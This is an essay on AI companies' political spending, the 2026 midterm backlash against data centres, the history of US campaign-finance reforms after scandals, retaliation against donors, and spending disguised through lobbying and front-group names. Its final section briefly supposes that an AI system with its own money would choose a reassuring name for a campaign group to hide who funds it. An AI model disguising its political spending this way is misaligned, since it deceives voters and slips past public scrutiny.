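Many winning Democrats had campaigned on data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took a hard line on them. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, add Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin and several Pennsylvania Democrats. They also mention the strong national swing that carried Democrats to victory in places they rarely win.

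*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centres in their communities, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. The researchers tried to separate the issue from party loyalty by adjusting for party, ideology and demographics, and opposition was still associated with voting Democratic.

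However, their article does not mention adjusting for prices or the war with Iran. A voter with a high electricity bill might blame both a nearby data centre and the president's party, without having any view on AI companies. President Trump was also promoting data centres, so voters may have taken their opinion of them from the party they already supported.

The survey also provides little evidence about political money. Asked to explain their opposition, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, 13 per cent distrust of AI or the industry, and 10 per cent utility costs. A company could provoke all of those reactions without donating to a campaign. To find out whether donations added to the backlash, researchers could compare similar districts with and without advertising by AI super PACs, and check whether Democrats gained more where the super PACs advertised.

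The 2023 and 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court races offer a rough comparison. Democrats campaigned against Musk by name in 2025, yet the conservative he backed lost by about the same margin as the one who ran without his help in 2023. Either the backlash was small or his money roughly made up for it.

CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican. A ballot measure lets them reject the data centre without abandoning their party, which may be why voters approved 40 of the 41 measures that Talking Points Memo counted, including some in conservative states. One of them, in Kansas, was about battery storage. So opposition to an industry can become law quickly where voters can decide directly. But these measures restrict buildings and do not limit the industry's political spending.

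### Reform after scandal

Past scandals have led to limits on political money. In 1905 a New York investigation found that life insurers had been giving policyholders' money to Republican presidential campaigns, including Theodore Roosevelt's in 1904. Roosevelt then asked Congress to ban corporate gifts, and in 1907 it passed the Tillman Act. No agency enforced the Act, and companies could get round it by reimbursing executives who gave in their own names. In 1973 American Airlines, Goodyear and other companies admitted giving corporate money to Richard Nixon's re-election campaign.

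Those gifts became public during the Watergate scandal, and Congress responded in 1974 with much broader limits. The table shows what happened to the main reforms.

| Reform | Scandal | How long it lasted | What weakened it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on corporate gifts to federal candidates (1907) | Insurers' gifts | Still in force | Gifts in executives' names, later corporate PACs |
| Caps on gifts to candidates (1974) | Watergate | Still in force | Unlimited gifts to parties, later super PACs |
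| Caps on campaign and independent spending (1974) | Watergate | Until January 1976 | Buckley v. Valeo |
| Public funding of presidential campaigns (1974) | Watergate | Major nominees used it until 2008 | Candidates who could raise more refused it |
| Ban on unlimited gifts to national parties (2002) | Enron's collapse | Still in force | Independent groups, later super PACs |

The rules on gifts have lasted much longer than those on spending, mainly because of Buckley v. Valeo. But donors kept finding other routes, and faster each time. Soft money, meaning unlimited gifts to parties, took about 20 years to become a major source of funds and reached roughly $500 million in the 2000 election cycle. After Congress banned it in 2002, independent groups spent about $400 million in 2004.

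Legislators also weakened enforcement once it threatened them. After the 1976 election, the new Federal Election Commission audited the campaigns of randomly selected House members and found major violations in about half. Members with major violations did about 5 percentage points worse at the next election than members who were not audited, Abby Wood and Christian Grose report at Good Authority. Because the commission chose members at random, this is much better evidence that voters punish politicians over money than the usual comparison of clean and tainted candidates.

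The result may understate the damage, because members with violations also made an average of three more trips home, which probably won back some votes. But the audits, which a later Congress defunded, exposed illegal conduct soon after Watergate, when voters were especially sensitive to it, so the result is a poor guide to how voters respond to lawful spending today.

New federal limits are unlikely soon. Democrats will control both chambers in 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. KJZZ's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) predicts few major laws and many investigations.

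### Retaliation against donors

Congressional committees can demand documents and compel testimony without the president's signature, and Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'* (2026) cites a Punchbowl News forecast that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia would be early targets because they were close to Trump. The forecast also includes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, though Amodei had given to the side that wants stricter AI rules. Not all of these investigations would be punishment for donations, since Democrats would probably have investigated Musk's work at DOGE even if he had given nothing in 2026.

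Hearings could still make political spending riskier. Subpoenaed emails can reveal meetings and promises that disclosure reports leave out, which would give the next campaign more to use against a donor.

A donor's own side can retaliate too. When Musk attacked Trump's tax bill in June 2025, Trump publicly suggested cancelling his companies' government contracts. Years of donations to Florida politicians gave Disney little protection in 2022. After it criticised a state law on teaching about sexual orientation and paused its donations, the legislature voted to abolish the special district through which Disney governed its own land.

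Ron Conway, the only named Democratic funder of Leading the Future, distanced himself from the network in mid-October and said he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit.

Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, told the same reporters that legislators would now be much more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending. If he is right, the industry's unpopularity weakens the threat of spending that makes a super PAC useful between elections. He has an interest in saying so, but the Clarity Act's failure supports his claim.

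### Spending that nobody notices

Most lobbying gets too little public attention to provoke a backlash. A lobbying report may name a bill but not the client's position on it or the wording the client wanted. Voters can't punish a company for a clause they have never heard of, and Culpepper argues that business tends to do best on issues that get little attention.

Donors can also disguise their public spending. Crypto's super PAC ran adverts about insulin prices, and firefighters promoted the billionaires' ballot measure in California. *Reading the Fine Print* describes ballot campaigns with names that suggest a grassroots movement, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes". In randomised experiments with ballot measure adverts, Lesenyie found that the most common form of disclosure leaves an unknown group as persuasive as a well-known, credible one. Most voters would learn little from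 the group's name, and an AI system with money of its own would have an unusually strong reason to choose a reassuring name.

Fear of a backlash may therefore affect how people spend money more than how much they spend. A company that expects its adverts to hurt its allies can move the money into lobbying, which few voters follow. Lobbying reports for 2027 will show whether AI companies are doing this.
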